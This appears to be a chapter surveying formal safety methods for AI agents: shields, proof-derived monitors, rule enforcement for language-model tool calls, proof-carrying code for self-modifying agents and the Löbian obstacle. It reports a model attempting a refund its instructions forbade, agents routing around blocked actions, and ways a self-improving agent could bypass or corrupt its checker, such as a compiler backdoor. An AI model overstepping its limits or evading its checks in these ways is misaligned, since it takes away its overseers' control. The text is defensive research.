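The same method handles rules that involve time. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues required a robot not to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, so the automaton also had to count steps. In another, the agent controlled the water level in a 100-liter tank by opening and closing a valve. Up to two liters could flow in each second, and the valve had to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevented the agent from opening the valve when the tank held more than 93 liters, because the level could rise by another six liters before the agent could close it.

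The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace the agent's choice when it is dangerous. If it replaces choices, it has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield corrects.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grids, a simulated car, the water tank and *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine. The shielded agents obeyed the safety rules throughout, even early in training, and most of them learned faster than unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of the simulation. Computing a shield took two seconds or less in the tests for which they report a time.

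A shield can guarantee that the robot never enters the pit, which no amount of learning can do, because the designers have supplied the knowledge that the agent in the room with two buttons lacked. The guarantee depends on that knowledge being correct. If the designers forget that B can also be icy, the proof does not cover what happens there. The shield also needs accurate information about which square the robot is on. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors for both. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, identifies the lack of such ground truth during operation as the main limit of run-time monitoring.

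Shields of this kind enforce only safety properties, which an agent can violate at a definite moment. They can't enforce "eventually reach the goal", because a robot that hasn't arrived might still do so later. The shield would allow a robot to walk back and forth between A and B forever, so the designer has to put the goal in the reward.

### Monitors that come from a proof

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so its states can't be listed as a grid's can. In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer therefore proposed deriving the limits on a learning agent from a proof about the equations of motion. They start from a theorem like the earlier one about cruise control and turn its safety condition into a monitor that checks each action before the agent takes it.

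The car in the earlier braking example needed 35 m to stop if it held its speed until its next decision, half a second later, and 37.8 m if it accelerated. When the car is 36 m away, the monitor blocks acceleration but lets the agent hold its speed. Half a second later, the car is 26 m away and needs 25 m to stop, so the monitor permits only braking.

Fulton and Platzer added a second monitor that compares the car's actual motion with the equations. If the road is wet and the car decelerates at only 5 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², its motion no longer matches the model and the theorem no longer applies. The agent may then try actions outside the proven set, on the grounds that its own experience is now a better guide than a model known to be wrong. This approach is sensible but offers no guarantee, and the warning can come too late. On the wet road, a car travelling at 20 m/s would need 40 m to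 stop, but the monitor would detect the problem only after the car had started braking with 26 m left.

A shield needs a finite list of what could happen next, and a proof-based monitor needs equations with limits on quantities such as braking power. Neither needs probabilities, but both become useless if the designers allow for too many possibilities. For example, a model in which any car may swerve at any moment leaves no safe action on a motorway. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with a shield that starts out restrictive and permits more actions as the agent gathers evidence about its surroundings.

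### Limits on average cost

Constrained Markov decision processes take a different approach to safety. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning, with states, actions and a probability for each possible next state. The constrained version adds a cost for bad events and asks for

the highest expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

If each crash counts as 1 and d is 0.01, the agent may crash once in a hundred attempts on average. It satisfies the constraint even if all of those crashes happen in the same rare situation, such as driving at night. A shield, by contrast, has to prevent every crash that is possible in its model.

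The agent can learn the costs from experience, so the designers don't need a model. But it then has to crash to learn what causes crashes, and it needs as many trials to estimate the expected cost as to estimate anything else. Even if the designers set d, the limit on expected cost, to zero, the agent would not know how to avoid its first crash.

Limits on average cost are still useful where no action is completely safe. Some newer shields combine the two ideas and block actions that make a violation too likely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers such guarantees. These shields need the environment's probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes learning them from data, which brings back the problem of very rare events.

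### Rules for language-model agents

Language models now act as agents too, by calling tools such as a search function or a payment system. Nobody can list all the states of a conversation, but tool calls have a fixed format that a program can check. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that uses this format to enforce rules about the order of calls.

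One rule for an online shop is that the agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order. In Agent-C, a developer writes that a call to the order tool requires an earlier, successful call to the tool that finds customers, and that the customer it found must own the order. Whenever the model starts to write a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record of what the agent has done. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then checks the extended record against the rules. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model write a different one before the tool runs.

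Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They counted a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model | Rules followed, without Agent-C | Rules followed, with Agent-C | Tasks completed, without | Tasks completed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

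Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules on their own. But the errors without Agent-C were serious. In one test, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. The smaller open model Qwen3-32B gained the most, completing 53 percent of the shop tasks with Agent-C, compared with 26 percent without it.

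*LogicGuard* (2025) also reports that a critic using temporal logic to check a language model's plans raised the share of household tasks completed in a simulation from 47 to 72 percent.

Other results are much less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of rules and checks for such agents. In one study, which used the same family of customer service tasks, a checker blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the checker blocked one unsafe action, the agents often found another that achieved the same goal. Dantas and colleagues call the loss in task completion the "verifier tax" and caution that the evidence for it comes from a single study.

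The contrast with Agent-C probably comes from what happens after a call is blocked. Agent-C steers the model toward a permitted call, and its rules cover the whole sequence of calls, so an alternative route that breaks a rule also fails. In its test tasks, the agent can always act safely by refusing or handing over to a human.

Some tasks have no such exit. Suppose a shop requires the agent to send a receipt after every payment, and the receipt tool stops working just after the agent has charged a card. No permitted call can then repair the violation. A shield checks later steps in advance, so it would have blocked the payment, but only if its model included the possibility of the receipt tool failing. Dantas and colleagues find that guarantees for language-model agents so far cover only single steps or short sequences, and they rank safety over whole plans among the most important open problems.

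Even perfect enforcement covers only what the rules mention. Agent-C checks tool calls, so it doesn't prevent the model from giving a customer false information in an ordinary reply. Someone also has to choose the right rules and express them correctly. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate a company's written policy into Agent-C's language. Dantas and colleagues report that only 25 to 34 percent of such translations had the right meaning on a benchmark for a different formal language, used for describing planning problems. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. If a translation leaves out the gift card, the agent will follow the rule in every conversation and still refuse refunds that customers are entitled to.

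## Requiring a proof for each change an agent makes to itself

A shield limits what a learning agent does, but an agent that rewrites its own program could remove the shield. One remedy is to let the agent propose any change, but install it only if it comes with a proof that a stated property still holds. Computer scientists developed this method in the 1990s for programs from untrusted sources and called it proof-carrying code. It carries over well to agents that change their own code, but much less well to those that change the weights of a neural network.

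### How proof-carrying code works

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presents a method for an operating-system kernel to run untrusted code safely at full speed. The code's producer has the harder task of finding a safety proof, and the kernel only has to check it.

One of their examples is a kernel that keeps a table with a tag and a number for each user. Users may read both but may change the number only if the tag is not zero. A user wants to install a small program that adds 1 to the number whenever this is allowed.

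1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. It contains a procedure that turns any program into a condition to prove, the rules of logic that a proof may use, and a precondition, which is what the kernel promises the program. Here the kernel promises to supply the address a of the tag. The program may read a and a + 8, where the number is, and may write to a + 8 if the tag is not zero.
2. The producer writes the program in machine code, runs the procedure, proves the resulting condition and sends the code and the proof together.
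3. The kernel derives the condition again from the code it has received, working backward from the last instruction. Every instruction that reads or writes an address adds the requirement that the program may do so, and every branch splits the condition into two cases.
4. A small checker confirms that each step of the proof follows one of the rules and that the proof establishes this condition. The kernel then runs the program without any further checks.

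For the table program, the condition is that for every address a and every content of memory,

precondition ⇒ a and a + 8 are readable, and (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ a + 8 is writable)

This follows directly from the precondition. The checker, about five pages of C, needed 1.4 milliseconds to confirm the proof.

If an attacker removes the tag test from the program, the condition requires a + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is, and the old proof no longer matches it. An attacker could change both the code and the proof, but if the new pair passes, the new program is safe too. The kernel therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the code. A digital signature is weaker in this respect because it shows only where a program came from, and a trusted author can sign an unsafe program.

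### The packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and 16 bytes of working memory, and write only to the working memory. It also prohibited changes to certain registers, and it guaranteed that every filter would finish by prohibiting backward jumps in the code.

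| The filter accepts | Instructions | Size including proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.8 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.1 ms |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.4 ms |
| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.7 ms |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. A simple theorem prover, which Necula and Lee call a toy, found each one in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help. The proven filters ran about ten times faster than the standard method at the time, which interpreted each filter and checked it while it ran, and about 25 percent faster than filters with safety checks inserted into their code. After 1,200 packets, the proven TCP filter had saved enough time over the interpreter to make up for the time spent checking its proof.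 Compared with the inserted checks, this took 28,000 packets, which arrived in about 28 seconds on the university network Necula and Lee measured.

Programs with loops were harder because a proof about a loop needs an invariant, a condition that holds on every repetition, and the prover could not find invariants. Necula and Lee wrote them by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, and they considered finding invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs. This obstacle is much smaller now that AI systems write long proofs about existing software.

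### A smaller trusted base

The kernel in this scheme relies on the procedure that derives the condition. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that this procedure had 23,000 lines of C in a later commercial system. If the procedure contains a bug, the producer may prove the wrong condition and the checker will accept the proof.

Appel removed the procedure. In foundational proof-carrying code, the policy defines each machine instruction as a relation between the computer's state before and after it. An instruction that would violate the policy, such as reading a forbidden address, has no state after it. A state s is safe if the program can never get stuck from there:

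for every s′ that the program can reach from s, there is a state s″ with s′ → s″

The producer has to prove this from the definitions of the instructions and the basic axioms of logic and arithmetic. Such proofs are harder to produce, but the host has to trust much less.

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) reduced the trusted base to under 2,700 lines. Of these, 1,865 define what "safe" means, and most of those describe the Sparc processor. An earlier proof-carrying system for Java had a trusted base of 36,000 lines, and ordinary Java systems had 50,000 to 200,000. They also mention that early web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, their system would contain about one such bug and the earlier proof-carrying system about twelve. This comparison is crude, but 2,700 lines are few enough for people to read carefully.

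### A fixed checker for a changing agent

Developers apply the scheme to a self-modifying agent by making the agent the producer and putting a checker, a policy and an installer in a part of the system that the agent cannot change. The agent proposes a new version of its program and a proof that the new version has property P. The installer replaces the old version only if the checker accepts the proof.

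If the first version of the agent has property P, so does every later version, because no version runs without a proof. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or on how it found each change. It also doesn't require one version to trust the next, since the same program checks every proof.

P must include the condition that the program never changes its own code except through the installer. Otherwise the agent could install a version that meets every other condition and then overwrites itself without a check. A verified kernel such as seL4 could enforce this condition from outside the program.

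Russell and colleagues ask how to verify systems that modify themselves many times in succession, but they do not mention proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee's *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (1998) appeared in a book about mobile agents, which are programs that move from one computer to another. In the blog post *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Necula's former student Adam Chlipala, now a professor at MIT, imagines AI agents that sell each other new skills as code, with each buyer checking a proof before it installs anything.

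Chlipala's *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* considers one system that improves itself. Suppose someone has proved that a compiler always produces programs that behave like their source code. If the compiler translates its own source code, the proof also covers the resulting compiler and any compiler that it produces from the same source. The verified compiler CakeML can compile itself in this way, but CompCert cannot, because it translates C and is written in another language. Chlipala proposes the harder challenge of building a verified compiler that compiles itself and also searches large numbers of alternative programs in parallel for faster ones.

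### A planner with a spending limit

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a workshop, and its policy is that one run of its planner may never spend more than L = $1,000. The current planner tries every combination of the available offers. With 30 offers, that is about a billion combinations. The agent proposes a faster planner that sorts the offers by value per dollar and goes through the list once:

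for each offer with price p: if total + p ≤ L, buy it and add p to total

The invariant is that *total* equals the money spent so far and is at most L. It holds at the start, when *total* and the money spent are both zero. Skipping an offer changes neither, and the planner buys one only after the test confirms that the new total is at most L. So the invariant still holds at the end of the list, which means the planner has kept to its limit.

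This proof assumes exact arithmetic. Suppose instead that the computer stores amounts in cents as 32-bit whole numbers, which start again from zero after 4,294,967,295. If the planner has spent $500 and the next offer costs $42,949,472.96, the computer calculates a total of $300. The test succeeds, and the agent agrees to pay almost $43 million.

Necula and Lee's rules describe the processor's arithmetic correctly, including this wraparound. Under such rules the agent cannot prove the invariant, so the checker rejects the new planner. The agent can repair the planner by making it also check that p ≤ L before it adds the two numbers. Both numbers are then at most 100,000 cents, so their sum is at most 200,000 cents and the proof succeeds.

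Programmers have already attached similar guarantees to code. *Proof-carrying Bytecode* (Gilmore and Prowse) describes Java programs that come with proofs of limits on the resources they use. The receiving computer checks the proof against its own policy and runs the program only if it conforms.

The new planner may still make worse purchases. If one offer costs $10 and is worth $20, and another costs $1,000 and is worth $1,500, the new planner buys the first and can no longer afford the second. The old planner would have chosen the second. The checker accepts the change because the policy covers only spending.

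### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, has to prove that a change is worth making. It is a design for a program that pursues a goal while part of it, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about possible rewrites of the program. Its designer supplies a utility function u, which measures success, and axioms that describe the machine and its environment. The machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that

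expected u if it switches now > expected u if it keeps searching

The right-hand side includes every alternative that the proof searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes is globally optimal, meaning that no alternative the machine could have waited for has a higher expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates this result, which is Schmidhuber's theorem. The theorem depends on the axioms, so a machine whose axioms describe its environment falsely could prove that a harmful rewrite is best.

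This is much harder to prove than a spending limit. Suppose the fast planner saves 10 cents of computing per run but sometimes makes a poor purchase, which costs $30 on average. The change is worthwhile only if poor purchases occur in fewer than one run in 300. That rate depends on the offers sellers will make, which the planner's code does not determine. The proof about the spending limit needs no such information, because it covers every possible list of offers. The Gödel machine also has to prove that switching now is better than waiting to find a superior planner, which requires a proof about its own future discoveries.

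Necula and Lee point out another advantage of safety proofs. If a program is too complicated to prove safe, its producer can add run-time checks that make the proof easier, as the test p ≤ L did for the planner, though the checks slow the program a little. An agent can't add a comparable check to make a change beneficial. This supports one of Bas Steunebrink's objections from 2015, that useful changes with a proof of benefit are very hard to find, but the objection is much weaker against proofs of safety alone.

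*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can judge improvements perfectly. Suppose a gate, the program that decides which changes to allow, always gives an answer, accepts every improvement, and rejects every other change. Someone could then write a new version of the agent that runs the gate on its own code and performs worse than the current agent if the gate accepts it, but better if the gate rejects it, so the gate would be wrong in both cases.

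A proof checker avoids the contradiction by rejecting every change that lacks a valid proof, including some good ones. The contradiction also disappears if the gate receives only a known, finite number of proposals and judges each by a test of limited length, because it can then test them all.

### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known system named after Schmidhuber's design, does not require proofs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes how the system changes the code of an AI programming agent and judges the new versions by their results on benchmarks. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes systems of this type as collecting benchmark gains "without proof obligations". Testing makes self-improvement practical because running a set of tasks is far easier than proving a theorem about expected utility.

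The developers confined the system to isolated environments and found no evidence of harmful behavior in the agents it produced. Most of the changes improved the agents' programming ability. The developers warned that if the benchmarks leave out a property such as safety, the process could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

For example, a benchmark of ordinary offers would probably never include one for $43 million, so the workshop planner with the arithmetic error would pass. If the benchmark measured only the value of the purchases, a planner that ignored the spending limit would even score higher than one that obeyed it.

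*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle way. Its framework accepts a change only after a statistical test supports the claim that the change improves a specified measure, and it limits the chance of error over the whole series of changes. For example, a developer who tolerates a 5 percent chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement could allow 2.5 percent for the first test, 1.25 percent for the second, and half as much for each test after that. The sum stays below 5 percent however many tests follow. Later tests need more trials, but the number grows slowly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the twentieth test would need about four times as many trials as the first.

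*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines when a gate can remain safe and useful over an endless series of changes. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and let TPRₙ be the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe and beneficial. The paper requires

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … to be finite, and TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … to be infinite

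A gate with a constant 1 percent error rate fails the first condition. If its errors were independent, it would have a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one of 100 unsafe proposals. A gate that became strict too quickly would fail the second condition and eventually stop the agent from improving. With a sound proof checker, every δₙ is zero for the stated property, so the first condition always holds. Whether the second holds depends on how often the agent can find a proof for a good change.

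*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies formal proof to a self-improving system called Antaḥkaraṇa, a runtime (the software in which agents operate). Its developers extended it in six stages and required each stage to pass a gate before the next began. In the last stage, a machine-checked proof shows that, in a model of the system, the self-governing loop cannot bypass the safety controls. The proof does not cover the running software. It also concerns the controls around the changes, whereas proof-carrying code would require a separate proof about each new version.

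### Changes to network weights

The scheme works best when the agent's behavior comes from code that a person or an AI can reason about. In a neural network, most of the behavior comes from the weights, and training may change billions of them slightly at once. Nothing in the new weights corresponds to a step such as "if total + p ≤ L" that a proof could rely on. A neural network verifier could check each new set of weights, but only if the network is small enough and someone can write the desired property as a formula.

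The developers can instead leave the model unverified and shield it, as Agent-C does, with a small conventional program that forwards an order only if the total stays within the limit. A proof about this program stays valid when the model's weights change, but the program would not detect that training had made the model more likely to choose a dishonest supplier.

### What the policy leaves out

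If the policy counts only the money spent today, a planner can sign a contract for payments next year and still satisfy the spending limit. An agent that searches hard for improvements may find such gaps in the policy more often than a human programmer would, because the checker does not reject a version for exploiting one.

A policy can also fail to require secrecy, as seL4's specification did when it let the scheduler pick any ready thread. Chlipala gives the example of an email server that may list an employee's messages in any order, and so could pick an order that reveals what is in the manager's inbox. As a partial solution, Chlipala suggests that designers completely specify a set of safe behaviors and let the system choose one. The designers may not predict which behavior it chooses, but they know what it will do after that. This may be practical for a compiler or an email server,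 but nobody knows how to write such a set of behaviors for a general-purpose agent.

### Changes to the checker

All these guarantees assume that the checker stays the same. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), an agent that can change which edits it accepts can keep performing well for a while as later corrections lose their effect. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015) raised the related concern that an AI system that can read the code of its containment software might find a way around it.

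An agent could also leave the checker's source code alone and change the tools that build it. Chlipala recalls a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to another program. Whenever this compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts the code that adds the backdoor, so the backdoor survives even though it appears in no source code. A self-improving agent that maintained its own compiler could corrupt a correct checker in this way. Appel and colleagues made their checker small enough for people to examine in machine language, which removes the need to trust a compiler.

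If the checker is fixed, the agent can never adopt a faster checker or a stronger logic, however useful it would be. The developers could let the agent replace the checker if it first proved that the new one accepts only true theorems, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that the agent cannot prove this in the current checker's logic, even for a new checker of equal strength.

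## Whether an agent can trust the proofs of its successor

An agent that acts only on proofs may want to build a successor that does the same, but first it has to prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. If both use the same theory, meaning the same axioms and rules of logic, the agent cannot prove this unless the theory contradicts itself. Russell and colleagues took the problem from Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and from the mathematician Nik Weaver. Researchers have found several partial solutions, and engineers can avoid the problem altogether as long as the agent never changes its own standards of proof.

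### Where the agent's reasoning stops

Suppose agent A₁ buys supplies for a workshop and may take an action a only after proving Safe(a) in a theory T. Safe(a) means that a never leads to spending above a fixed limit, even through later payments under a contract. A₁ wants to build A₂, a more capable agent that follows the same rule.

A₁ cannot check A₂'s future actions one by one, because if it could predict them all, it would already be as capable as A₂. MIRI calls reasoning under this restriction Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched for them and could reasonably believe that it was trying to win.

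So A₁ has to prove a general statement:

for every action a, if A₂ takes a, then Safe(a)

Write □φ for "T proves φ". By reading A₂'s code, A₁ can prove that if A₂ takes a, then □Safe(a). It still needs the step from there to safety:

□Safe(a) → Safe(a)

Anyone who relies on T believes this, but A₁ may use only what T proves, and T does not prove it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They called agents that can approve successors like themselves "tiling" agents, because the design repeats like tiles in a pattern.

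The obstacle prevents an agent from repeating the argument that justified building it. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a harmless default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests better ones. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the result is at least as good as the default. Its designers can see that it will never do worse than the default, provided that T's theorems are true. The agent cannot prove the same about a successor with the same design, because it cannot prove that T's theorems are true. The paper shows that the Gödel machine has this problem too.

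### Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. It states that T does not prove its own consistency:

T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1)

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

In other words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. The derivation uses three facts about provability:

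- **Necessitation:** if T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because it can verify a finished proof step by step.
- **Axiom K:** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining two proofs gives a third.
- **Axiom 4:** T proves □φ → □□φ, which is necessitation carried out inside T.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to its own provability. Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic. L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ", so T proves

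L ↔ (□L → φ)

Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves each of these lines:

1. □L → □(□L → φ), from the definition of L, necessitation and axiom K.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 1 and axiom K.
3. □L → □□L, which is axiom 4.
4. □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. L, because line 5 is what L asserts.
7. □L, from line 6 and necessitation.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

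Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is "0 = 1". The statement that T is consistent is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

For the workshop, let u be the action of paying $43 million at once. If T proved □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a, it would prove □Safe(u) → Safe(u). By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(u), and A₁ would be free to pay. The same argument applies to every action, so adding the missing step to T as an axiom would let T prove every action safe. A better theorem prover would not help, because Löb's theorem limits what T can prove. Limits on a real agent's memory and time do not by themselves solve the problem either, since researchers have proved a version of the theorem for agents with such limits.

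The same argument affects theories of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents, become inconsistent once they can express sentences like L. In one of them, KD45, an agent's beliefs obey the three rules above and never include a contradiction. If □ means "the agent believes", this last condition is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and Löb's argument derives 0 = 1 from it. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the obstacle and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

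### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares explain why it is dangerous for an agent to assume that its successors reason correctly. Their example is an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice with the same code.

The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. It waits, reasons the same way at every later step, and never presses the button.

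An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does not make this mistake. It cannot prove that its later self's proofs will be true, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. In this case, the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from procrastinating. A good solution has to let an agent approve a sound successor without letting it put off its task forever.

### Trusting only weaker theories

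The obvious fix is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆. This works for only seven successors, because an agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor.

Starting at a higher level only delays the point at which the agent runs out of levels. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so even an idle agent can use up a level whenever it relies on what it will prove later. At one level per second, a million levels would last less than 12 days. Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, which T₆ itself does not prove.

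Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of true theories in which each proves that the next is sound for a certain class of statements, so every agent in the sequence can have a successor. These statements assert that a condition holds at every time ℓ, where a program can check the condition for each ℓ. An example of such a condition is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". The class includes many safety properties but excludes "someone eventually presses the button", because no check up to a fixed time can refute it.

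Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that maximize a total reward in which later rewards count for less. After enough steps, the remaining rewards together are too small to matter, so a program can compare two totals to any desired accuracy by adding finitely many terms. They still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

### A number that nobody specifies

Another idea of Fallenstein's, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for a whole number but no axiom that fixes its value. Its special axiom is

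if the theory proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1)

Each agent may take an action only if it proves that the action is safe for the next κ steps. Suppose A₁ takes one safe step and then hands over to A₂, which follows the same rule. A₁ knows that A₂ will have proved its own action safe for κ steps. The axiom lets A₁ conclude that this action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Together with the first step, this gives the κ safe steps that A₁ had to prove. A₂ can approve A₃ in the same way.

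The axiom is consistent because the theory's theorems are true whatever κ is. If κ is 0, the axiom holds trivially, so the theorems are true. That makes the axiom correct when κ is 1, so the theorems are true then too, and so on for every number. Someone outside the system can therefore conclude that the agents will stay safe forever, but the agents themselves cannot, because their rule doesn't cover anything after step κ. An agent would have no objection to a successor that was certain to fail one step later.

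Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, reached a similar device by starting from an easier problem, a machine with an assistant that only proves theorems. When the assistant reports a proof of φ, the machine learns that T proves φ. But it is instructed to act on φ, not on the fact that T proves φ, so it has to check the whole proof itself, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

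Designers could also let the machine act on "T proves φ". This fixes the simplest case, but the machine might prove "either φ is true or T proves φ" without being able to prove either half. It should act, since either half would be enough, but the added rule doesn't cover this case. The rule also fails if the machine is allowed to act on "φ(n) holds for every n" but has proved only that T proves φ(n) for every n.

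Weaver's solution adds a new term, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect justification. The axioms allow the machine to infer "φ is assertible" from φ, but not, in general, to infer φ from "φ is assertible". The theory can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The designers instruct the machine to treat "φ is assertible" as a reason for any action that φ would justify. This settles the cases above because the trust is now in the instructions for acting, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. However, the machine can no longer assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

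Weaver thought letting the second machine act for itself was much harder. The first machine then has to approve all of the second one's future judgments at once. In Weaver's construction, machine i acts if it can prove that its goal is "assertibly assertible ... achieved", with "assertibly" repeated according to a number κᵢ, and each κᵢ is one more than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't satisfy this forever, because the sequence would eventually fall below zero. But any single proof uses only finitely many of these conditions, which ordinary numbers can satisfy, so no contradiction follows. Weaver called the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubted that the problem as posed had a standard solution.

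### Reflection in a proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the idea in software. They programmed HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), to produce theorems of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". They did this by constructing, inside HOL, a model of HOL, which is a mathematical structure where all of HOL's axioms hold. Everything HOL proves is true in that model, and they showed how to ensure that φ means the same inside the model as outside it.

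HOL cannot prove that such a model exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms do not guarantee its existence. With this assumption, HOL can prove that plain HOL is sound, but not that the strengthened system is. An agent that relied on the assumption could therefore approve only a successor that did without it, as in the sequence from T₇ down to T₀. To avoid this, they also implemented model polymorphism, which is related to the unspecified κ and needs an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

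Fallenstein had worried that theory alone would give researchers a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lay. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Fallenstein and Kumar ran into problems that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious. The worst came from HOL's type system, which allows one theorem to cover many kinds of object. They next planned to use Kumar's grant from the Future of Life Institute to build toy agents on this foundation.

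### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but an agent could also believe, without proof, that its theory is probably right. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a system that assigns a probability P to every statement, including statements about P. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which rules out a consistent language that can define truth for all its own sentences. Their system is certain about its own probabilities, but only up to a margin:

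if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

A sentence G that means "P(G) is less than ½" shows why the margin helps. If P(G) were below ½, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were above ½, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be exactly ½, and the paradox is avoided because the system cannot determine whether P(G) is exactly ½ or slightly less.

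Christiano and colleagues proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists but did not show how to compute it. Fallenstein later found that agents that use it can procrastinate in almost the same way as the agent with the button, so replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove that danger.

Reflective oracles handle self-reference by answering at random whenever a definite answer would cause a paradox. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, agents that can consult such an oracle can reason consistently about other agents that consult it. An agent can then model other agents that are as capable as itself, which most formal models of ideal agents do not allow. But the oracle is idealized, and no ordinary program can fully replace it.

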